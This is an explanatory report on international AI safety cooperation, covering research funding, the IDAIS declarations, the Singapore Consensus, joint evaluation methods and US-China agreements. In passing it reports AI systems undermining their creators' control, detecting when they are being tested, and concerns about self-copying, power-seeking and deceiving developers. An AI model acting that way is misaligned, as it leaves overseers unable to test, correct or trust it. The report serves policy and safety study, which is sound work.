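As part of its proposal for an international AI project, Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* suggests that governments use grants, prizes and advance market commitments to speed up AI systems that help people deal with the risks of other AI. Its examples include systems for forecasting, analysing policy and finding agreements that would benefit both sides. A prize, unlike a grant, pays only for success. In an advance market commitment, a buyer promises to pay a set amount for a product that doesn't exist yet, provided it meets an agreed standard.

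Most of this would count as capability-focused research. Forethought justifies it by appealing to differential technological development. It argues that governments would make better decisions about the most dangerous systems if they had excellent forecasting tools before those systems arrived. Forethought admits that others might adapt a permitted model to do something dangerous, but thinks the benefits could justify a little more risk.

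Suppose a forecasting system costs £20 million to develop and a government promises £50 million for the first one that meets its standard. A company with an even chance of winning expects £25 million and will probably try. If four equally good companies compete, each expects only £12.5 million, so some will stay out. The government could pay every company that succeeds, but that would cost it more. Small university groups may not be able to enter because they would have to find the £20 million first, so grants suit them better.

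The buyer also has to write down the standard in advance. Forethought suggests technical benchmarks, which can work for forecasting because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. This is harder for safety research because many safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability, so a careless buyer could end up paying companies to make their models more powerful. A buyer can reduce that danger by keeping some tests secret and withholding part of the payment until the product has worked in use.

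Prizes for work already done may attract people by making a topic more prestigious. Physics World's *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon, finds study* reports that prizewinning topics gained 37% more newcomers and kept 55% more of their scientists than similar topics without a prize. Part of the difference may exist because committees choose topics that are already about to grow. But a prize for good safety research costs much less than paying established scientists to change direction, and it may influence students before they have chosen a research direction.

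## Shared research priorities and joint testing between countries

Funders in different countries can fund research on the same few safety problems and neglect the rest, and two governments that test the same model can publish results that can't be compared. Since 2023, scientists and officials have tried to avoid this by drawing up common research priorities, jointly reviewing the evidence on AI risks and developing common test methods. None of these efforts is legally binding on companies or governments.

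### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

In October 2023 four computer scientists convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. They were Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum, an organisation that takes no money from AI companies, supports the series. The fifth and latest meeting took place in London in April 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

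Participants typically discuss the risks for a few days, write a joint statement and sign it in their own names. In Beijing and Shanghai, they then presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives, and IDAIS reports that the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic. Some signatories work for AI developers, though their signatures don't commit their companies. Zhang Peng, chief executive of Z.ai, signed in Beijing, and Anthropic's Sam Bowman signed in Venice.

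| Meeting | Main concern | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of advanced AI | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic risks | "Red lines" that AI systems must not cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safety as a global public good | Emergency agreements, proof of safety from developers, more money for safety and verification research |
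| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception and loss of control | Compulsory safety tests, red lines that others can verify, systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state groups | Testing before release, restricted access, screening of DNA orders |

The first statement was fairly general. It called on governments to prevent the worst outcomes and rein in "reckless competition", as quoted in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. The Beijing signatories were much more specific and wanted to prohibit systems that can seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* also quotes them as saying that no system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval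 and assistance".

The scientists in Venice proposed enforcing the red lines by requiring developers to demonstrate to their own governments that a system won't cross them. An international body could later set standards, and countries could make market access depend on compliance, according to the extracts in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

Developers have not kept to these lines. The Shanghai signatories wrote that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. The London statement, printed in Chinese and English in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), warns that some systems can now carry out attacks that used to take specialists weeks.

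The London signatories therefore want developers who build systems that are good at cyberattacks to test them before release, give defenders early access, check users' identities and delay wider release where necessary. They no longer expect developers to avoid building such systems. They also want a legal compact to set the thresholds for testing and delay, because they don't think voluntary promises are enough.

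The London statement forecasts that, if current trends continue, non-state groups with very few resources will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities by about April 2027. On biology, the signatories ask governments to fund long-term research on safeguards. They also say that research on defences against biological attack should avoid advancing offensive capabilities as a by-product. This is much the same problem as a capability externality in AI safety research.

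### The Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) is more useful to a funder than the IDAIS statements because it lists research problems in some detail. It draws on the first International AI Safety Report and on research agendas from companies, governments and academics. An eight-member committee sent a draft to the more than 100 people from 11 countries attending a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025, and the organisers revised it over several rounds of comments. They wanted to keep the points on which researchers broadly agree, so the text is a poor guide to what they dispute.

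The document divides safety research into assessment, development and control. Assessment means finding out how severe and how likely a harm is, for example by testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack. Development means specifying how a system should behave, building it accordingly and checking the result. Control means monitoring a system in use and intervening when it goes wrong. These groups overlap. For example, a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons could belong to development or control, depending on whether the filter counts as part of the system.

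*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) updated the list after a second meeting in May 2026, with contributors from 13 countries. It made "societal resilience", previously a subsection of control, a fourth area because the growing number of incidents shows that prevention isn't enough. That area includes patching software faster, reporting incidents and screening orders for synthetic DNA. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs.

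Some of the priorities are specific enough to turn into a grant application. For open-weight models, the contributors want better ways to remove dangerous knowledge before release, and tests of whether someone can restore it with further training. They also want evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance took part, but all contributors spoke for themselves, not for their employers.

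The priorities are less helpful for dividing a budget. Casper and Mindermann's summary for policymakers covers seven areas, from cyberattacks to mental health, but doesn't rank them, so a funder who can afford only two would still have to choose. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues call for a third of research budgets but don't specify which problems should get the money.

Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. On child sexual abuse material, they consider the science fairly mature and think the main obstacles are standards, adoption, and safeguards that people can easily remove. Research grants alone would not address much of that problem.

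### Areas of mutual interest

Both editions give reasons why competitors would share safety work. Tegmark and colleagues describe "areas of mutual interest", where developers would benefit from sharing information or research results widely. They compare this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards. Their examples for AI include risk thresholds (levels of danger at which a developer has to act), evaluations, risk-management standards and some verification methods.

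The 2026 edition defines these areas more cautiously, as work on which developers can collaborate with minimal risk to themselves. This is a lower bar, because low-risk collaboration may not be worth the effort.

Mutual interest gives a company a reason to share a test it already has, but each company would still rather let the others pay for the next one, as in the eight-group example. The comparison with aircraft makers is also incomplete, because regulators can ground an unsafe aeroplane. That gives Boeing and Airbus a reason to cooperate that AI developers in most countries don't yet have.

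### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for a shared review of the scientific evidence on advanced AI. Bengio chairs it, and the British institute provides part of its secretariat. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) prepared the second edition, which came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026).

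More than 30 people write the report. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and then a panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society comment on a combined draft. The panel gives only technical feedback. The writers decide which comments to accept, so governments can't veto a finding. Governments don't have to agree with the findings, and the report recommends no policies.

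The second edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first covered, to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. It is meant to help with what it calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

A yearly report has trouble keeping up with the technology. The February 2026 edition estimated that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In April the London signatories, including Bengio, wrote that frontier systems complete coding work in hours that would take expert teams weeks. Both claims can be true, since a system can sometimes succeed at a long task without doing so reliably. But an official who read only the first would think the problem much less urgent than one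 who read only the second.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD each nominated a member of its panel. The 29 countries include China but not the United States. Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), a commentary, describes the American absence as a refusal to back the report, but gives no official reason for it.

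Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation at the Indian summit, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Yet the United States signed the main summit statement, after declining to sign the previous year's, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. The safety report creates no global governance, so that objection alone doesn't explain why a government would stay out of it.

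The lack of US government support affects the report's political standing more than its content. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard and Carnegie Mellon helped write it, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed it. But American officials have less reason to rely on a document their government didn't support. Bengio says in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that "the ball is in policymakers' hands".

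### The network of AI safety institutes

Reviewing evidence together works better if the people who produced it used comparable methods. Making methods comparable has become the main task of the AI safety institutes. Ten members formed an international network in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

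*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers, whereas the EU's AI Office regulates the European market. The paper also reports critics' concerns that the institutes might duplicate the work of standards bodies, neglect problems such as bias, or get too close to the companies whose models they test. The last problem is hard to avoid because an institute without legal powers generally needs a company's consent to test a model before release.

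In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announces that the United Kingdom will coordinate the network's work. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, present the change as part of a wider trend.

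After meeting in San Diego, the members published eight points of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* in February 2026. Most are rules of good measurement that would apply to any test. Evaluators should state what they want to find out, describe their methods so others can repeat the test, estimate the uncertainty and check for errors. They should also consider several languages, because a safeguard that works in one may fail in another.

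The members did not settle whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", an account of how what it measures could lead to harm. Some evaluators use one, but others pointed out that tests on public benchmarks don't always measure risk. Ren and colleagues found that many benchmarks mostly track general capability, so without a risk model, institutes could agree on a good way to measure something that tells them little about safety.

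### Why two testers get different results

Joint testing, such as the exercise that the American and British institutes ran together, can show where results depend on the tester more than on the model. Suppose that a model gives a dangerous answer to 10% of harmful requests each time somebody asks. A tester who tries every request once will report 10%. A tester who tries each one ten times, and counts it as a failure if any attempt succeeds, will report

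1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

if the attempts are independent. Both results are correct, but a minister who compares them might conclude that the second tester had a far more dangerous model.

Scoring can cause a subtler error, because testers often use another AI model to judge the answers, and this judge may be less accurate in some languages. Suppose the judge flags 80% of dangerous answers in English and 50% in Swahili, and wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers in both. If 10% of the English answers are dangerous, it will flag 12.5% of all the English answers. If 15% of the Swahili answers are dangerous, it will flag about 11.8% of all the Swahili answers, so the tested model will look slightly safer in the language in which it is more dangerous. People who read both languages could find the error by checking a sample, which is one practical reason to test with institutes from several countries.

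If two institutes each test a different random sample of 200 requests and the true failure rate is 10%, their results can also easily differ by up to 6 percentage points by chance. A joint test with shared requests, settings and scoring rules removes some of the differences between institutes' results and makes the causes of the rest easier to find.

The network's first guidance document addresses several of these problems. Members finished it around the time of a machine-learning conference in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It explains how to choose benchmarks, match the settings used to generate answers, compare scoring criteria and get a model to perform as well as it can. The guidance is voluntary and meant for outside evaluators.

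Members also wrote papers on three questions they had left open in February. Singapore's institute discusses how to test a whole system, including its tools and filters, instead of the model alone. France's institute advises evaluators with little money to first ask which decision a test could change, then start with a cheap version of the test. Canada's institute recommends being open about aims and methods but withholding dangerous details and successful jailbreaks.

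The Canadian advice reflects a conflict between letting other countries see a test so they can repeat it and keeping the questions private so that developers don't train on them, deliberately or not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Ten institutes that use the same method could therefore all miss the same dangerous behaviour.

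### China and the network

China does not belong to the network. Araujo and colleagues looked at a separate Chinese AI Safety Network in 2024 and found little government involvement. They couldn't tell whether its projects were new or work the participating institutions would have done anyway.

The American government belongs to the testing network but did not nominate anyone for the safety report's panel, while the Chinese government nominated someone for the panel but does not belong to the network. People from both countries take part in IDAIS and the Singapore Consensus, though mostly as individuals. The listed contributors to the 2026 Singapore text include staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, but nobody from the American institute.

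China can use the network's methods without joining, because the guidance is public. The London signatories ask each leading country to build its own capacity to test for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, and they place particular responsibility on the United States and China. If Chinese and American testers used the same settings and scoring rules, each side could at least understand the other's results, though it would still have to trust that the other had reported them honestly.

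### Effects on research so far

The influence of these documents on one another is easier to trace than their influence on what researchers do. The Venice signatories built on the Beijing red lines, the Singapore texts borrow much of their structure from the International AI Safety Report, and the network's guidance builds on an American standards document. Influence on funding is harder to establish. In 2026, a year after the first Singapore text, Casper and Mindermann still only hoped that the consensus would inform research funding, and they wrote that investment in capabilities continued to outpace safety efforts.

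Agreement between the documents is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the same people produced them. All four founders of IDAIS sat on the steering committee for the 2026 Singapore text. One of them, Bengio, chairs the International AI Safety Report, and the other three are among its senior advisers. The agreement shows that leading Chinese and Western scientists can sign the same text, but not that separate groups reached the same conclusions independently.

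Better evidence would be a funding call that adopted a priority from one of these texts and drew applications from researchers who had previously worked on something else. Joint funding from several governments isn't enough evidence by itself. Canadian and Australian public bodies help pay for the UK-led Alignment Project, and all three countries belong to the network, but they might have funded the project together even without the network.

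Sceptics can reasonably say that such texts let governments look active without doing much. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, dismissed the Indian summit's statement as another round of generic voluntary promises. That criticism applies less to a test method, which people can use whatever the motives of the governments that paid for it.

The best argument for this work is that any later agreement would need it. Suppose two countries agree to delay the release of any model that gives dangerous answers to more than half of a set of harmful requests. Under the two test methods described earlier, the same model would score 10% in one country and 65% in the other, so the first country would release it and the second would accuse the first of cheating. Negotiators would then have to settle the technical disagreement over test methods during a political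 dispute.

Differences in vocabulary can cause the same kind of trouble. In the Singapore texts, "verification" means showing that an AI system meets its specification. In arms control, it means checking that another country keeps its promises. The Venice signatories used the word in roughly that second sense when they asked for research on whether claims by developers and states can be trusted. Two delegations could therefore both promise more money for verification and then fund entirely different research.

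## What rival countries can share

Governments that compete over AI still have reasons to share some safety work, because an accident or attack that starts in one country can harm another. But helping a rival make its AI safer may also make that AI more powerful or give away secrets.

Rivals have cooperated on other strategic technologies, as Bucknall and colleagues point out. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods for checking nuclear tests, which helped them make progress on arms control. The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, so they have less reason to fear a surprise. American and Russian space agencies pooled money and skills for the International Space Station. The closest precedent for AI safety is probably a lock on nuclear weapons, because one country gave this safety technology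 to its main enemy.

### Permissive action links

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for permissive action links, which typically require a code before anyone can set off a nuclear weapon. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States gained by making one less likely.

Bucknall and colleagues draw on Jeffrey Ding's history of such transfers, *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), to explain why this one worked. Both governments could see the benefit, and the early locks were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing sensitive information about their weapons.

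Sharing becomes riskier as the device becomes more complicated. An engineer can explain the idea of a coded lock in a few sentences, and the other side can then design its own. But if the lock is part of the weapon's electronics, explaining how to fit it requires discussing those electronics, so either the side giving help or the side receiving it has to reveal its design. AI safety methods also vary in how much sharing them reveals. A developer can tell a rival that two people should have to approve any copying of a model's weights while revealing almost nothing. But it can't teach the rival to train a model that resists jailbreaks without revealing something about how it trains its own models.

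Experts on the two sides also need to know each other. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary that applies the nuclear case to AI, says earlier contact between American and Soviet experts was important to the success of that transfer. A lack of such contact hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances otherwise favoured sharing. Three countries are a small sample, and American relations with them differed in many other ways. Still, contact requires few resources, and a government can't establish it quickly when the need arises.

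Experts can sometimes keep talking after officials stop. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear security, reports that strategic competition has derailed official cooperation between China and the United States in that field. In July 2026, NTI and two Chinese organisations still held a two-day meeting of experts from both countries. They met at a centre outside Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier.

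In the Pakistani case, American officials also feared that better control over its weapons would lead Pakistan to keep more of them ready to fire. If a lock halves the yearly chance that any one ready weapon goes off without authorisation, but the country then keeps three times as many weapons ready, the total risk rises by about half. RAND worries that making AI more reliable could likewise encourage China to use it in military systems where it still isn't reliable enough. The same worry applies to any country, including the United States, that trusts its AI more after a modest improvement in safety.

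### Four risks of sharing

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish four risks that a government takes when it works on AI safety with a rival:

- **Advancing the frontier.** The work may raise what the most capable AI systems anywhere can do.
- **Helping the rival more.** The rival may learn something that the leading country already knew and so catch up.
- **Exposing other secrets.** A study of how AI could attack a country's digital infrastructure, for example, may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.
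- **Giving openings for harm.** A partner could misuse shared equipment, or hide a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

The first two risks, advancing the frontier and narrowing the gap between rivals, are easy to confuse. Suppose the leading country's best model scores 100 on an index of capability and its rival's scores 80. A joint project that adds 5 points to both moves the frontier to 105 but leaves the gap at 20. If the project instead teaches the rival something the leader already knew, the rival might rise to 90, which would halve the gap but leave the frontier at 100. People who worry mainly about losing control of AI would object more to the first project, while those concerned mainly with national power would object more to the second.

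Bucknall and colleagues then rate the four risks in four areas where governments or researchers already cooperate or have proposed to. The areas are verification (methods for checking claims about an AI system or the equipment behind it), protocols (agreed procedures and standards), infrastructure (the hardware and software that safety researchers use), and evaluations (tests of what models can do and how safe they are).

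| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

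### Why verification and protocols look safer

Verification checks a claim that somebody has already made, so the parties can decide beforehand what each will learn. If a developer says it trained a model on a particular set of data, the other side can use a verification method to check whether that is true. An evaluator trying to find out what data the developer had used might learn far more. The Open Skies Treaty limits what each side learns in a similar way, by allowing aircraft to carry only certified sensors with a set resolution.

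Verification research still carries some risk. Inspectors who visit a data centre to count chips may also see its security systems. A partner that helps to build a checking tool could hide a flaw in it that lets the partner cheat undetected later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Joint development also makes a country more likely to trust a tool, because its own engineers helped to build it.

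Protocols look safer still because they mostly record common knowledge. Two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be to report, and what the report should contain. None of this requires access to a model. The main danger is political. Bucknall and colleagues note that countries and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own industries, and that Chinese organisations have promoted telecommunications standards that China could then impose on foreign firms. They consider such misuse the exception. Political pressure could also make a protocol less scientifically sound.

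### Why infrastructure and evaluations look riskier

A shared cluster of chips would let researchers who can't afford their own run experiments on large models, but a partner could also use it to build something dangerous. Sharing offers some protection, because other users may notice what the partner is doing. Software for running tests, such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, carries much less risk and reveals little about anyone's national systems. The network of AI safety institutes used both tools in a trial exercise.

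Evaluations are risky to share mainly because testers learn how to get more out of a model. For example, researchers found that adding "think step by step" to a request made language models much better at many tasks. A newer technique of this kind would be valuable to a rival. A test of a dangerous skill also lets anyone trying to build that skill measure their progress, and RAND adds that developers could use a test of cyberattack skills to train a model in those skills.

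Other evaluations reveal much less. Two countries could test whether models produce false or biased statements, or develop ways to detect when a model was trained on the test questions. They could also test the systems that monitor AI models instead of the models themselves. Differences within a research area may therefore matter more than differences between areas. A government would probably do better to judge each project by what its partners will see and have access to than to approve all verification research and reject all evaluations.

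### What the ratings don't settle

Bucknall and colleagues don't claim that their four risks are the only ones or that they have found the best areas for cooperation. They don't oppose governments working together on infrastructure and evaluations, and they take no position on whether existing rules for managing research with rivals are good enough.

The ratings are judgements, and most of the differences between them are small. No area gets a rating above moderate, and verification and evaluations get the same rating for openings for harm, so a government that cared most about sabotage would find little reason in the table to prefer one to the other.

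The larger gap is that Bucknall and colleagues rate only the risks of each area and leave the benefits to later research. Protocols score well partly because nobody has to share anything new, which may also limit how much they achieve. A joint evaluation that reveals a dangerous flaw in both countries' models could be worth a moderate risk. But an agreed definition of an incident could be very useful in a crisis, even if it contains no new science.

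RAND is more cautious about technical work. It prefers to discuss risk management, which dangerous abilities should count as red lines, and how to run a safety institute. Many safety methods also advance capabilities or serve aims that the United States opposes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can train a model to favour either freedom and equality or Communist Party ideology. In a few cases, discoveries about what happens inside models have inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers who can't buy enough advanced chips, including those in China.

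These objections apply mainly to methods that change or explain a model. They are much weaker against methods for confirming which data a developer used or how many chips it ran. Bucknall and colleagues' case for technical work on verification therefore still holds against most of them, though the security risks in data centres remain.

Another possible objection is that skilled Chinese researchers will make most of the same discoveries anyway. RAND partly accepts this but replies that even a lead of a few months could be important, particularly if AI progress speeds up. This reply is stronger for training methods, where a few months' delay may protect an American lead, than for safeguards, where the same delay leaves everyone exposed to Chinese systems that lack them.

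The United States could also learn from China about incident reporting. In early 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of it, while American officials were still debating how such a system should work. RAND adds that China's lack of a single official safety institute needn't prevent talks, because several Chinese organisations do similar work.

### Cooperation between researchers

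American and Chinese scientists cooperate much more than their governments do. AI researchers from the two countries write more papers together than those from any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, and it then stayed ahead. But most safety papers by American researchers have no foreign author.

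These figures, from ETO, stop at 2022 because later data were incomplete. The United States began its broad restrictions on chip exports to China in October 2022, so the figures can't show whether scientists have cooperated less since then.

Ending joint papers would protect fewer secrets than it might seem, since the authors publish their results anyway. Beyond the paper, a co-author gains the practical knowledge that people pick up by working together. That knowledge could matter a great deal for a project on training methods and hardly at all for one on how to define an incident.

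Universities already have rules for foreign partnerships. Under typical guidance, researchers should consider whether someone could misuse the results and whether a partner has military links. They may also have to check the partner against sanctions lists and consult the US list of export-controlled goods and software. These checks identify risky partners and some risky products, but few help a researcher decide whether a particular safety project would reveal a useful way to get better performance from a model.

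### The September agreement

The US and Chinese governments have mostly discussed AI at a general level. AI first appeared on the agenda of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023, and officials held a dialogue on it in Geneva in May 2024. That November the two presidents agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Donald Trump and Xi went further when they met in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces what each government published. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and a channel for the two countries to communicate about incidents. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council used almost the same words but wrote "AI" throughout. It said the next exchange would take place in November,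 while the White House said it would take place by November.

The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese text calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference in names is probably harmless, but it shows how closely one has to compare such texts.

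The incident channel is the more practical of the two measures, but the announcement left out most of the details needed to make it work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other.

If an AI agent under test in California broke into a hospital's computers in Shanghai, both governments would surely call that an incident. If the developer instead stopped the agent just before it left the test network, China might still want to know, but the United States might see no reason to report it. Agreeing on how to handle such cases is the kind of work on protocols that Bucknall and colleagues consider low-risk, and the governments would gain more from doing it before the first serious incident than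 after.

Neither measure commits anyone to slowing development. After the summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

### Bessent's plan and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

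How risky such an exchange would be depends on what "best practices" means, and Bessent's description fits two kinds of sharing. Officials could compare when developers test models, how they report the results and who checks them, which would mostly be sharing protocols. They could also compare the prompts and tools that make a model perform best at cyberattacks, which are the most sensitive part of evaluations.

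*Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi called for cooperation on AI as Trump arrived for their next meeting. They met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". He considered this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

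The Chinese account is more general. According to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". That could cover far more than military decisions, but Xi doesn't promise any particular military rule in the words Rediff quotes. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The September measures have a firmer basis because both governments published them.

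TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would have to decide what makes an action "major" and how much a person has to do. Suppose an AI system proposes 200 targets in an hour and an officer approves them all, spending 18 seconds on each. The officer has taken part in every decision but has hardly had time to find a mistake. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

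In Bucknall and colleagues' terms, the military understanding is coordination without collaboration, because each country would apply the rule to its own forces. It was probably easier to agree on than an exchange of testing methods because it requires no joint research or transfer of technology. Neither The Straits Times nor VOA mentions such an exchange among the results of the Shenzhen meeting.

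At the summit, Trump opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Afterwards he sounded more willing to regulate, though he remained vague. He spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted moderate safety rules, according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. He also said he would not accept regulation that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", and that "whoever wins SI wins".

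The two armed forces have also continued to talk. Officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November and unsafe encounters at sea in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported on 3 December that a memorandum on preventing military accidents was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. Trump and Xi were due to meet within days, for the fourth time that year. The slow progress on the memorandum is a bad sign for the AI channel, because navies have decades of experience with dangerous encounters between ships and nobody has comparable experience with AI incidents.

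### How the two sides see the danger

American officials often describe China as part of the danger. Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese models were behind AI-based attacks and that the best defence was for American companies to stay ahead. On this view, a project that makes AI safer but helps China catch up could leave Americans less safe. The risk of helping the rival catch up therefore outweighs the other three, and cooperation is acceptable only if it does not reduce the American lead.

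Chinese policy documents put more weight on development and equal access. The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which Xi announced in October 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control, as Xi also did in Shenzhen three years later. It also opposes exclusive groups and one-sided measures that hold back other countries' AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mainly about using AI throughout the economy, and aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027. A government with such plans has good commercial reasons to want reliable AI, but those reasons don't necessarily extend to preventing rare catastrophes.

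Chinese officials worry about more than ordinary harms such as bias, data leaks and fraud. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, deals with those problems at length, but it also mentions that future AI could copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. The framework doesn't show how much money or attention that possibility receives compared with the rest.

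Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, two of the founders of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, are among the leading Chinese scientists who prioritize extreme risks. RAND found that key staff at some Chinese institutions have expressed concern about dangers to the whole planet. In 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments drafted by a think tank under the industry ministry.

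Opinion is just as divided in the United States. In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good", while Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A Chinese scientist who fears losing control of AI may therefore agree more with some American politicians than with a Chinese official whose job is to spread AI through industry.

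Disagreement about who threatens whom may matter most for cooperation. An American official can regard chip controls and an incident channel as parts of the same safety policy, but a Chinese official may see the controls as an attempt to hold China back, and so find it harder to believe that the United States wants to cooperate. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, seemed to recognise this suspicion when he said on 1 December that the United States was not pursuing "the strangulation of China".

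### Rival groupings

Both countries are also building groups of partners. In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China wants to base in Shanghai. China presents it as a way to coordinate rules and share the benefits of AI, especially with developing countries. In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica with partners including Japan and South Korea to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres.

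The two groups have different purposes, so a country could in principle work with both. Neither is mainly a safety research programme, but they could affect safety research if each developed its own standards for testing and reporting. A company that sold models in both markets might then have to run two sets of tests, and officials would find it harder to compare results.

Friendly countries can share more than rivals can. They could exchange sensitive evaluations among themselves and limit talks with rivals to protocols and verification. This would make some projects much safer for the countries involved. But if all the detailed safety work happened inside such groups, experts from rival countries would have fewer chances to get to know each other, and RAND's reading of the nuclear cases suggests they may need that contact later.

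### Export controls and joint research

American export controls limit what Chinese researchers can do, whatever the purpose of their work. According to Bessent, Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence in November 2026. He said they had ordered few because China was building its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the limits. The new limits also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power.

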